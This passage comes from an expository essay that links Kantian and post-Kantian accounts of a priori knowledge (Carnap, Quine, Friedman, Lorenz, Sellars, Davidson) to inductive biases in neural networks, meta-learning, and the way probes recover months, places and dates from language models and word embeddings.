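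Rudolf Carnap applied a similar idea to whole languages. To talk about a new kind of thing, such as numbers, we need new words and rules for using them, which he called a linguistic framework. Within a framework, we can find out whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk by looking, or whether there is a prime number above a hundred by proving it. Carnap called these internal questions. Philosophers also ask whether physical things or numbers exist at all. Carnap replied in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* that to be real in the scientific sense is to be an element of the framework, so we can't sensibly ask whether the framework itself is real, only whether it is worth using.

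Lewis and Carnap both needed a boundary between the principles we adopt and the facts we discover using them. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951), W. V. Quine argued that there isn't one. Philosophers usually drew it by calling some sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", analytic, meaning true because of what their words mean. Quine found that attempts to define "analytic" were circular. You can explain the example by saying that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, and define synonyms as expressions you can swap without making a true sentence false. But in some languages you can also swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", because the same animals have both. To exclude such pairs, you have to consider sentences about what is *necessarily* true, and Quine thought we could make sense of such necessity only if we already understood "analytic".

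Quine also argued that we never test a sentence alone. When a prediction fails, we can blame the hypothesis, the equipment, the mathematics or, in principle, the logic. We can keep any sentence if we change enough of the others, and we could have reason to give up any sentence. He agreed with Lewis and Carnap that we choose frameworks for practical reasons, but thought we accept ordinary scientific hypotheses in the same way.

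### Function without certainty

Michael Friedman, an American philosopher and historian of science, agrees with Quine that every principle is open to revision, but thinks Quine missed a difference in what principles do. Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science*, defends a version of Kant's a priori that changes over time. Newton's physics is one of his main examples. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies, and his laws of motion connect force with acceleration, which we can observe. Without the laws of motion, the law of gravitation would make no predictions about how things move, so we couldn't test it by observing them. The laws of motion don't depend on the law of gravitation in the same way, because Newton could have combined them with a different law of gravitation and still made predictions.

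Quine's point that everything is revisable doesn't refute Friedman, because a principle can be constitutive even if physicists later replace it. Similarly, chess players can agree to change how bishops move, but they can't do so by making a move in the game.

Quine could still deny that science has anything like a separate set of rules. Carlson, in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, defends him differently, by distinguishing how our beliefs depend on one another from how evidence supports them. The laws of motion could then have a special place in the structure even though evidence bears on all of it. If Carlson is right, Quine can accept much of what Friedman says about Newton, and the two disagree mainly about how scientists move from one set of constitutive principles to the next. Friedman (2009), in *Einstein, Kant, and the relativized a priori*, emphasises the role of philosophical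 reflection in this process and traces a path from Kant to Einstein through Helmholtz and others. This is good evidence that philosophy helped with relativity, but one case can't show that scientists always need it.

### Forms that a species acquired

In 1941, the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* that we are born ready to perceive things in space and to think in terms of causes because our ancestors evolved that way. He thought the forms of the mind suit the world for the same reason that a horse's hoof suits the ground of the steppe before the foal has taken a step. These forms are prior to anything an individual experiences, but the species acquired them through evolution.

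In Lorenz's account, animals with unsuitable ways of perceiving left fewer descendants. The world can therefore shape the forms of knowledge without any individual learning from experience that, for example, space has three dimensions and passing that knowledge on. This possibility is easy to miss if we ask only whether knowledge is innate or learned.

It is less clear that Lorenz was explaining what Kant meant. Kuhle (2003), in *Kants Lehre vom Apriori in ihrem Verhältnis zu Darwins Evolutionstheorie*, points out that structures produced by evolution can change and could have been different, whereas Kant claimed that his forms were absolutely necessary. Kant objected that if God had given us the categories, their necessity would be only a fact about us. The same objection applies to evolved categories. Lorenz's appeal to evolution also relied on ordinary causal reasoning, so his account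 can't reassure someone who doubts all such reasoning. It can still explain why our forms fit the world to the extent that they do.

An animal's survival doesn't show that its forms of knowledge fit the world closely, because natural selection acts on what animals do, and an animal can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose that one rustle in a hundred is a hawk, that a bird uses 1 unit of energy to fly away, and that it loses 1,000 units if it stays when there is a hawk. A bird that stays loses 10 units on average, so it should always fly. A bird that takes every rustle for a hawk is wrong 99 times out of 100, but it survives just as well as a bird that judges the odds correctly and also flies every time.

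The bird still has to tell a rustle from silence, so even a useful error depends on detecting a real difference. Errors are also harder to sustain in a form that an animal uses for many purposes. A monkey that saw every branch as closer than it was might avoid collisions sooner, but it would fall short when it jumped. An animal that uses one sense of space to jump, reach for fruit and find its way home is under pressure to get distances roughly right for all three. Evolutionary success is therefore fairly good evidence that our sense of space is accurate at the scale of our bodies. It is weak evidence about space at the scale of stars, where Euclidean geometry is inaccurate in ways that did not affect our ancestors' survival.

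### Sellars on the given

All these accounts seem to need something for the forms to work on, which many philosophers have called the given. Lewis described it as a chaos in which the mind finds or imposes order. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that nothing free of concepts could serve as the foundation of knowledge.

Sellars argued that three claims are attractive separately but can't all be true: that sensing a red patch gives you the knowledge that it is red, that the ability to sense is unlearned, and that the ability to know facts such as that something is red is learned, because it takes concepts. If the first two were true, we could know such facts without learning, which contradicts the third. Sellars rejected the first claim. He thought that sensations help to cause our beliefs, but that having a sensation is not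 yet knowing anything.

Sellars argued that we need background knowledge even to know how things look to us. His example is John, who works in a tie shop. When the shop gets electric lighting, John calls a tie green and then sees in daylight that it is blue. He learns to say that it "looks green" indoors. To say this, he has to know what it is for a tie to *be* green and that some lighting is misleading.

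Helmholtz's theory of signs is consistent with this argument as long as we treat signs as effects of the world and not as things we know simply by having them. Reichenbach had already seen part of the problem when he noted that someone looking at a pressure gauge may also see the maker's label, and has to pick out the pointer as the relevant part before the gauge can test a law. Sellars thought that we can question any claim, though not all of them at once, so observation can still correct the concepts it depends on. In the eclipse measurements, for example, the astronomers relied on Euclidean geometry in the telescope while they tested it near the Sun.

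### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, objected more generally to the distinction between a scheme that organises and the content it organises. He therefore also rejected the idea that people with different schemes might live in different worlds, each with its own truths.

Davidson identified schemes with languages, and held that languages share a scheme if we can translate them into each other. A completely different scheme would then be a language that we could not translate at all. He asked what could make us think that it was a language.

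One suggestion is that the strange language would organise the world, or experience, in its own way. But organising a wardrobe means arranging the clothes in it, and organising the world or experience likewise requires several things to arrange. If we say that the language organises objects, or sensations, we have already described its subject matter in our own terms and can begin to translate it.

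Another suggestion is that the language would fit the evidence. Davidson replied that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so the strange scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. He did not think we could make sense of this. The logician Alfred Tarski had required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" for every sentence. The second half translates the German sentence. Davidson concluded that we can't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

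Davidson then considered languages that we could translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, in slightly different positions. Your friend may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. You have to work out his meaning and his beliefs together, and Davidson argued that you can do so only by assuming that he is right about most things, an assumption called the principle of charity. You can still discover that you and he disagree, but you never have to conclude that he has a different conceptual scheme rather than just different opinions.

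The step from truth to translation is the weakest part of the argument. A physics textbook is full of truths that a six-year-old can't translate into anything she understands. Davidson could reply that she can learn physics, and that her language will grow as she does. That reply would limit his conclusion to schemes that no outsider could ever learn. *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth* (Goldberg, 2012) argues that Davidson also treats charity as constitutive of a scheme, and so illustrates the view he was attacking.

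Reichenbach's and Friedman's views don't require untranslatable schemes. A physicist can explain Newton's principles and Einstein's in the same language, and show where one set approximates the other. Davidson had no objection to concepts changing in this way. His argument is more damaging to Lewis, who held that the given has no order of its own.

### Translation when the inner states are measurable

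Davidson's interpreter has only people's words and the circumstances in which they speak. Someone who studies a neural network can also record and change its activations, so part of his argument does not apply to her. If one network encoded the months as points on a ring and another used a lookup table, she could establish this by measurement even if their outputs were identical. So if a "scheme" is only a representational format, schemes can differ.

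A researcher needs something like translation to say what an activation is *about*, because a probe pairs the network's states with her own words. She can describe unfamiliar distinctions in the same way. For example, Llama-3.1-8B keeps months 9 and 21 apart during addition although both are September, and this is easy to say in English. This fits Davidson's view that we recognise differences against a shared background.

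Measurement doesn't remove the problem of the yawl either. Suppose a model's activation for "August" is where she would expect September to be, and its later layers calculate correctly from there. The model might use "August" to mean September, or it might represent August, wrongly, as the ninth month. Recording that activation more precisely would not help her decide, but asking the model other questions would. If it answers that August has 31 days and is named after the emperor Augustus, it is probably representing August and has the number wrong. This is still Davidson's method, although she can apply it to activations as well as answers.

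She might also find a pattern of activation that matches no human concept. If intervening on it changed the output, she would have reason to think that the network uses a distinction people don't normally draw. To identify the distinction, she would have to describe when the pattern occurs and what difference it makes, which would begin to translate it. If she couldn't, she would not know whether the network had a concept that people lack or whether several unrelated things happened to produce the same pattern.

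## How learned inductive biases differ from fixed ones

Kant and his successors disagreed about whether experience can change the forms of knowledge. Researchers can often determine by experiment whether a neural network's biases are fixed or learned.

### Why every learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without biases can't generalise. To see why, suppose there are sixteen objects, one for each combination of red or blue, square or triangular, big or small, and striped or solid. Someone has a rule that puts each object in or out of a group, and tells you the answers for ten of them. Of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules, 64 agree with all ten answers, because each of the other six objects could be in or out. If the big red striped triangle is one of those six, 32 of the 64 rules include it and 32 leave it out. You therefore can't use the ten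 answers to predict whether the triangle is in the group unless you prefer some of the 64 rules to others, perhaps because "all the red ones" is simpler than a long list.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a neural network with more parameters than training examples has infinitely many parameter settings that fit those examples exactly but disagree on other inputs.

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorems generalize this point. If we average over all possible rules, weighted equally, every learner gets the same score on cases it hasn't seen. With the sixteen objects, that score is 50%, even for a learner that always gives the opposite of the sensible answer.

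All learning methods would be equally good in practice only if all 65,536 rules were equally likely to come up. Only eight of the rules depend on a single feature. Most have no description much shorter than a list of their members, and people rarely need to learn rules like that. The problems people care about may also have a lot in common, so the theorems don't show that each kind of problem needs its own learner.

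### Biases fixed before training

A convolutional network detects a pattern by sliding one small grid of weights across a picture. Because the weights are the same everywhere, if a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the network's response to it moves too, though this is only approximate at the edges and where the network shrinks the picture. A network with separate weights for every pixel would have to learn to recognise the cat in each place. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that a well-matched design can give exact guarantees that no amount of training data can supply.

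A network's architecture can make a large difference to how well it learns. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained networks from random starting weights to tell 20 handwritten characters apart, with five examples of each. The convolutional networks got 73.6% right. Plain networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, got 28.5%, and transformers got 11.9%, compared with 5% for guessing.

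Transformers, the design behind current language models, pass information between tokens by attention. Each token's new activation is a weighted average of information from the tokens around it, with more weight on those that match it best. This calculation doesn't depend on position, so with attention alone, the word "dog" would get the same activation in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog". (Models like GPT-2 get some information about order because each token can draw only on earlier ones.) Engineers therefore add a signal for position. Bencomo and colleagues used a set of sine waves, so anyone who found waves in those transformers' activations for position should first suspect that they came from this added signal.

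The output layer favours a particular format. A language model's last step compares its final activation, h, with a vector u for each token, and makes the token's probability proportional to exp(u · h). For any two tokens, then,

log [P(August) / P(May)] = (u_August − u_May) · h

The right-hand side is a linear probe with its offset set to zero. A linear probe on the last layer of any such model can therefore recover exactly how strongly the model favours "August" over "May" as the next word. The design guarantees this regardless of what the model has learned about the calendar. Earlier layers can use other formats, but anything that affects the choice between two words must lie along a direction by the last layer.

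Gradient training, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters to reduce error, also has an inductive bias. Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example pairs inputs of 1 and 2 with a target of 5. Weights of (1, 2) fit this example, and so do (5, 0) and infinitely many others. Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so here it moves the second weight twice as far as the first. If it starts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the other solutions fit the data equally well.

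Large networks are harder to analyse, but they also tend to learn simple functions. This helps explain why networks flexible enough to fit almost any training set still do well on new cases, a puzzle that Mingard and Rees (2025) describe. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) attributes the preference for simplicity to common choices of architecture. It studies the preference with parity problems, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of k chosen bits are 1, and a larger k makes the problem more complex. Transformers showed a stronger preference for simplicity than plain networks did, and they learned better from noisy data. Plain networks gained more from extra data when the problem was very complex, so a preference for simplicity helps only if the right answer is fairly simple.

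Most of these biases make some solutions easier to reach without ruling others out. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that such soft constraints matter more in large networks than hard limits on what the networks can represent.

### Learning what to expect from a bag of marbles

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains how a learner could acquire a bias from experience. Its example is a set of bags of marbles. You draw one black marble from a new bag and want to know how likely the next is to be black.

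Suppose every marble is black or white and the bag is large. A learner can describe its expectations about the bag with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which spreads belief over the possible proportions of black marbles. The numbers a and b act like black and white marbles already counted, though they need not be whole numbers. After one black marble, the probability that the next is black is

(a + 1) / (a + b + 1)

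Suppose three learners each draw one black marble from a new bag and estimate the probability that the next marble will be black. A learner with a fixed Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every proportion as equally likely, estimates 2/3. A learner whose earlier bags were each all one colour may have learned a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, which puts most of the belief on bags that are nearly all black or nearly all white. It estimates 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. A learner whose earlier bags were evenly mixed may have learned a Beta(20, 20) prior, and estimates 21/41, or 0.51. The learner with the fixed prior would have to draw ten black marbles in a row to reach the second learner's estimate of 0.92.

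A calculation shows how earlier bags can have this effect. Suppose a learner starts by giving the three settings equal weight, then draws two marbles from each of five bags and gets a matching pair every time. The chance of a matching pair is 0.92 under the first experienced setting, Beta(0.1, 0.1), 0.67 under the fixed one and 0.51 under the other. The probabilities of five matching pairs are therefore about 0.65, 0.13 and 0.04, respectively, so the learner now gives Beta(0.1, 0.1) about 80% of the weight. If it then draws one black marble from a sixth bag, it estimates a 0.86 chance that the next marble from that bag will also be black.

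Kemp and colleagues use the term "overhypothesis" for a belief about what bags in general are like. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the more useful example that things of the same kind often have the same shape. Kemp and colleagues say that some overhypotheses must be innate, and the calculation supports this. A learner can acquire a bias from experience only with the help of biases it already has. Here, the learner had to start with some settings to choose among and had to assume that the sixth bag would resemble the first five.

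### Starting weights as a learned bias

A network can carry a learned bias in its weights. Suppose earlier training had left the two-weight model at (4, −2) instead of (0, 0). Training on the same example, in which inputs of 1 and 2 should give 5, then moves the weights to (5, 0). Both models fit the example perfectly, but given inputs of 1 and 0, the model that started at (0, 0) predicts 1 and the one that started at (4, −2) predicts 5.

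Meta-learning searches for useful starting weights on purpose. In a common version, model-agnostic meta-learning, a program picks a task, copies the network, trains the copy briefly on some examples and tests it on others. It then adjusts the *original* weights so that the next copy will do better after the same brief training. If θ stands for the starting weights and α for the step size, one step of training gives the copy the weights

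θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

Here L_train is the copy's error on the training examples, and ∇ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest. Meta-learning searches for the θ that minimizes the average *test* error of θ′ across many tasks. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the resulting starting weights as a learned prior, like the Beta distribution for marbles.

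In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a network a prior of their choosing. They started with a Bayesian model that generates formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One rule allows an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B, as in ACCB. The model gives higher probability to languages whose rules use fewer building blocks. McCoy and Griffiths then meta-trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads one token at a time, for 25,000 rounds on languages drawn from this model.

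They then tested it on 56 languages. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while the meta-trained LSTM came close to the Bayesian learner. The meta-trained LSTM took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

A bias has the most influence when the data leave the most undecided, and the meta-trained network's advantage nearly vanished when the networks had plenty of English to learn from. After training on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children, it had a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary network. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text differed more, at 51.2 and 57.4.

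It is less clear whether the network had acquired the intended prior. McCoy and Griffiths removed the building block for repetition from the Bayesian model and meta-trained new networks. These networks did worse on languages that need repetition, as expected if the prior had carried over. But they would also have done worse if they had never developed a mechanism for handling repetition.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, separated these explanations. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages, favouring simple ones in some runs and complex ones in others, and found no clear difference in later learning. Meta-training on a single language could help as much as all 5,000 if that language required something useful such as counting. One such language consists of strings with equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s, in that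 order. A similar kind of network that can't learn to count in this way gained nothing. The researchers didn't look inside the LSTMs for a counter, so the evidence is indirect, but it favours the view that the networks had learned to count rather than to expect simple languages.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the counting was limited. The researchers trained one of McCoy and Griffiths's networks on 1,000 strings of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s, with at most 16 of each. It got a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it could predict where a string should end only up to 38 *a*s, although the rule has no upper limit and an LSTM can represent it. When the researchers trained the network for longer on small sets of examples, it began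 to overfit. They conclude that meta-learning had supplied a favourable starting point rather than a prior. A prior keeps restraining a learner however long it studies the same data, as the 0.1s do in the marble formula. Starting weights are still a learned bias, but further training can gradually remove it.

Learned inductive biases can provide much of the benefit of a well-chosen architecture. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models of four architectures. On handwritten characters, meta-training raised transformers' accuracy from 11.9% to 89.6%, close to the convolutional networks' 94.9%. When meta-training covered only ancient alphabets, transformers reached 55.4% and convolutional networks 89.8%. The learned bias depended much more than the convolutional design on new characters resembling those used in meta-training.

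A second test used remainders, such as the 2 left over when 14 is divided by 12. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks on divisors from 1 to 20. For every network design, the mean squared error was below 0.3 on those divisors and above 50 on divisors from 21 to 40. When given points from a larger divisor, one LSTM produced curves that clearly didn't fit the points and instead resembled those for the divisors used in meta-training. The curves therefore reflected the meta-training data rather than the new data.

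### What a network can learn from brackets

Ordinary pretraining also creates learned biases, and it can do so even when the earlier data is about something quite different from the later data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained transformers on the output of simple algorithms. Training on balanced brackets raised a small model's accuracy at finding an item in a list from 10% to 98%. Larger models first trained briefly on algorithmic data, such as lists with the duplicates removed, reached the usual performance on English with 55% of the usual text.

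When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the algorithmic sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed their order, the small models' gains disappeared. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The gains therefore came from structure in the sequences, and the network stored what it learned from them in a precise arrangement of weights.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* with brackets that may cross, as in "([)]". A billion-parameter model trained first on these brackets needed 33% fewer training tokens in total to do as well on English as one trained only on English. Training first on random strings made later learning worse, as did training too long on brackets. After the models had learned English, their performance on grammar still depended on attention heads that had developed during the bracket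 stage.

When a model is trained on brackets before English, some of what a researcher later finds in it could come from the brackets, which contain no facts about people or places. It is still uncertain why this transfer works. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) considers two possible sources, a resemblance between the earlier and later data and a more general change in how the model learns.

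### Telling the two kinds apart

| | Fixed bias | Learned bias |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Architecture, objective or optimiser | Earlier data |
| What revises it | A change of design | Further training |
| How to detect it | Read the design; test networks with random weights; check that it survives a change of data | Check that it is missing from random networks and changes with the earlier data |
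| What it is evidence of | The designers' choices | What the earlier data rewarded |

None of these tests is enough alone. If a pattern is already present in a network with random weights, the data can't have produced it. But a pattern that appears only after training didn't necessarily come from the data. For example, the two-weight model's bias toward small weights comes from how gradient training works and has no effect until training starts. Retraining on altered data, as with the invented year that never starts again, is more informative, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model.

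A learned bias carries information about the data, though it need not summarize them. Goodale and colleagues' networks benefited as much from one counting language as from 5,000 varied ones, so one could not tell from the benefit which languages the networks had seen. It is safer to infer that something in the data made counting useful.

An inductive bias can be learned in one network and then fixed in others. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to numbers between its other steps. Engineers normally choose these curves by hand. Teney and colleagues instead trained two adjustable curves of 64 values each, along with the rest of the network, on one dataset. They then froze the curves, discarded everything else and trained new networks with them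 from random weights.

On all seven datasets, networks outperformed the standard design when their curves were trained on the same kind of data. Curves trained on mathematics mostly made networks worse at prose and code. The no-free-lunch theorems could not have predicted this, since they contain no information about which data people will use. When Teney and colleagues scrambled the token order before training the curves, the curves worked very poorly, so the 128 values must normally capture something about structure. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, found that curves tuned for one small algorithmic task seldom helped with another.

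The curves in one of the new networks are set before it is trained, so for that network they are a fixed bias, but they carry information about a dataset it has never seen. Whether a bias is fixed or learned therefore depends on which training run we mean, much as Lorenz thought that a form could be innate in an animal and acquired by its species. The same is true to some extent of standard designs, because engineers keep the ones that worked well on earlier data.

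### Kant's constraints written by hand

Richard Evans's Apperception Engine is an unusually clear case of fixed bias. Evans, a computer scientist, wrote conditions that Kant placed on experience into a program. The program receives a series of observations and searches for a short set of rules that explains them. It accepts only theories that meet the conditions. For example, relations must connect all the objects to one another, and rules must connect each moment to the next.

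Suppose a light is on, off, on, off. A bare list of the four states would fit the observations but wouldn't connect them. The program has to find something like "if the light is on, it will next be off, and if it is off, it will next be on", along with the constraint that the light can't be both at once. It learns these particular rules from the observations, but Evans built in the requirement that there be rules. Kant divided our knowledge of causes in the same way.

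*Exactness at Inference* considers the objection that designing a vocabulary by hand builds in the answer. It replies that a network has just as much of a prior, but one spread across many design choices, where nobody can point to it, whereas people can read, dispute and replace a written vocabulary. This is a good defence of stating one's assumptions, but they are still assumptions rather than findings. The Apperception Engine can only describe a series in terms of causes, so its description is no evidence that the series was causal. If a language model with no such requirement turned out to represent causes, its training data would be a much more plausible source.

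### Can a learned bias be constitutive?

A constitutive principle, in Reichenbach's sense, has to be in place before evidence can count for or against a claim. The learned Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior doesn't meet this condition. It makes the learner expect each bag to hold marbles of one colour, but drawing a white marble after a black one from the same bag counts against that expectation, and enough mixed bags would reverse it. The learner's habit of sorting marbles by bag is a better candidate, because without it no draw could be evidence about whether bags are uniform.

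The concepts a learner can express may also play this role. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to express some of them. No example can then count in favour of those concepts, so the program cannot learn them. Utgoff and Mitchell proposed that programs should extend their own languages when this happens, which would make the limits revisable, as Reichenbach thought constitutive principles were.

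A language model's token vocabulary is both learned and constitutive in this sense. Engineers commonly build it by running a program that repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text. They then freeze the vocabulary, and every prediction the model makes is about these tokens, as is every error that training corrects. Text can't be evidence for or against anything the model has learned until it has been divided into tokens. But the vocabulary itself came from data, and engineers can replace it, though they would normally have to retrain at least part of the model.

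Most learned biases in networks are more like the Beta prior. For example, a prompt could override the learned calendar order of the months in the largest model David and Fomin tested.

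## Whether decoded months, places and dates come from the world or from text

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released that year. They ran 39,585 place names through the models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They used the same method to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures and the places and dates in four smaller datasets.

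They scored the probes by R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Probes of the largest model scored 0.911 on places they had not seen and 0.835 on death years, but only 0.359 on places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that language models learn something that reflects the real world, rather than a mass of superficial statistics.

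Gurnee and Tegmark also saw that a probe could produce what looked like a map even if the model stored only which country each place is in. The probe could learn a latitude and longitude for every country and put both Lyon and Bordeaux in the middle of France. The geography would then come from the probe rather than the model. To check for this, they trained probes with one whole country left out and tested them on that country. For the largest model, about 16% of the predictions for other places then fell closer to a place's true position than the prediction for that place did. The figure was 7% when the country was in the training data, and random guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had a map of its own.

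Researchers already knew that text contains a lot of geography. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, compared the contexts in which newspapers mentioned the 50 largest US cities. When they placed cities with similar contexts close together, the positions correlated with real latitude and longitude. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, then predicted the coordinates of cities in Middle-earth from how often Tolkien's novels mention them together. Middle-earth is fictional, so text can convey the spatial structure of an imaginary place if its author imagined it consistently.

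### How counting words produces a ring

Karkada and colleagues worked out how this kind of structure gets from text into vectors. They started with static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence.

They first counted how often each pair of words occurs within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. Let P_ij be the frequency of the pair i and j, and P_i and P_j the frequencies of the separate words. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The researchers filled a matrix M with a measure of how far each pair departs from chance:

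M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times that often.

Standard embedding methods such as word2vec learn, to a good approximation, the main eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives one axis of the embedding. A word's coordinate on that axis is its number in the eigenvector (scaled to length 1) times the square root of the eigenvalue, so words spread out most along axes with large eigenvalues.

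The main assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March have the same entry as June and August. Wikipedia data fit this fairly well, and the entry for two months falls smoothly as the gap between them grows.

Four seasons are enough to see what follows. Suppose each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0.2 with its opposite:

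| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. Multiplying the list (1, 0, −1, 0) by winter's row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, by spring's 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, by summer's 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and by autumn's 0. The result is 0.8 times the original list, which is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.2, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2.

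The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate them. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.8 put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These points are evenly spaced around a circle in the order of the year. They form a circle rather than an ellipse because the two eigenvalues are equal. The remaining eigenvector puts winter and summer at 0.22 and spring and autumn at −0.22, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find the same saddle when they plot the months in three dimensions.

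The lists (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are the cosine and sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Waves appear here because the matrix replaces each season's number with a weighted sum of the numbers around it, and it gives equal weight to the two neighbours at the same distance on either side. For a cosine wave, each such pair adds up to

cos(x + d) + cos(x − d) = 2 cos(d) cos(x)

This is the wave's value at x multiplied by a factor that depends only on the distance d. Summing over all distances therefore gives the same wave, rescaled. The same holds for sines and for waves that go round more than once, so any matrix whose entries depend only on distance around a loop has waves as its eigenvectors. With twelve months, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues because the entries fade gradually with distance. The two most prominent axes are therefore the cosine and sine of a wave that goes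 round once a year, and plotting one against the other gives the ring.

Historical years don't wrap around, so the first and last years have neighbours on one side only, and the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave is low at one end of the period and high at the other, and the next is high in the middle and low at both ends. Together these two waves make an arch, and faster, weaker waves add ripples to it. Much the same happens with places, but in two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built a matrix using only the distances between the states' centres. Its main axes varied slowly across the map, and the researchers found similar patterns in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

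This theory also explains why a linear probe can recover a date. The probe takes a weighted sum of coordinates, and a weighted sum of enough sine waves can approximate a straight line. A linear probe should therefore be able to recover dates from embeddings built only from word counts, and it does so when the counts come from Wikipedia.

The mathematics covers only static embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that their geometry resembles what the theory predicts, but the match is imperfect. The curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them, so the kinks reflect what people write about rather than the passage of time. In Gemma, the strongest axis for the states separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from one-token names. That axis comes from how Gemma's tokenizer splits text and is unrelated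 to geography.

### Removing the months' own counts

If the ring came only from sentences that mention two months, removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues ran a milder test, since deleting the sentences would also reduce the counts for their other words. They set the matrix entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and left all other entries unchanged. The months still formed a ring in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

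The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so two months that occur with similar words end up close together even if they never occur with each other. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

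Karkada and colleagues attribute the robustness to a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects how often many words occur. If N words depend on it, the eigenvalues for the yearly wave grow in proportion to N. They edited only 144 entries however large N was, so the edit makes almost no difference when there are enough seasonal words.

This supports a link to the real year better than the original ring did. Hundreds of words vary with the seasons because the weather does, and an accident in how people list months could not produce that pattern. But the ring still comes entirely from word counts, which reflect who was writing. People in Chile ski in July, but English text associates skiing with December because most of its writers live in the northern hemisphere.

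### The same probes on static embeddings

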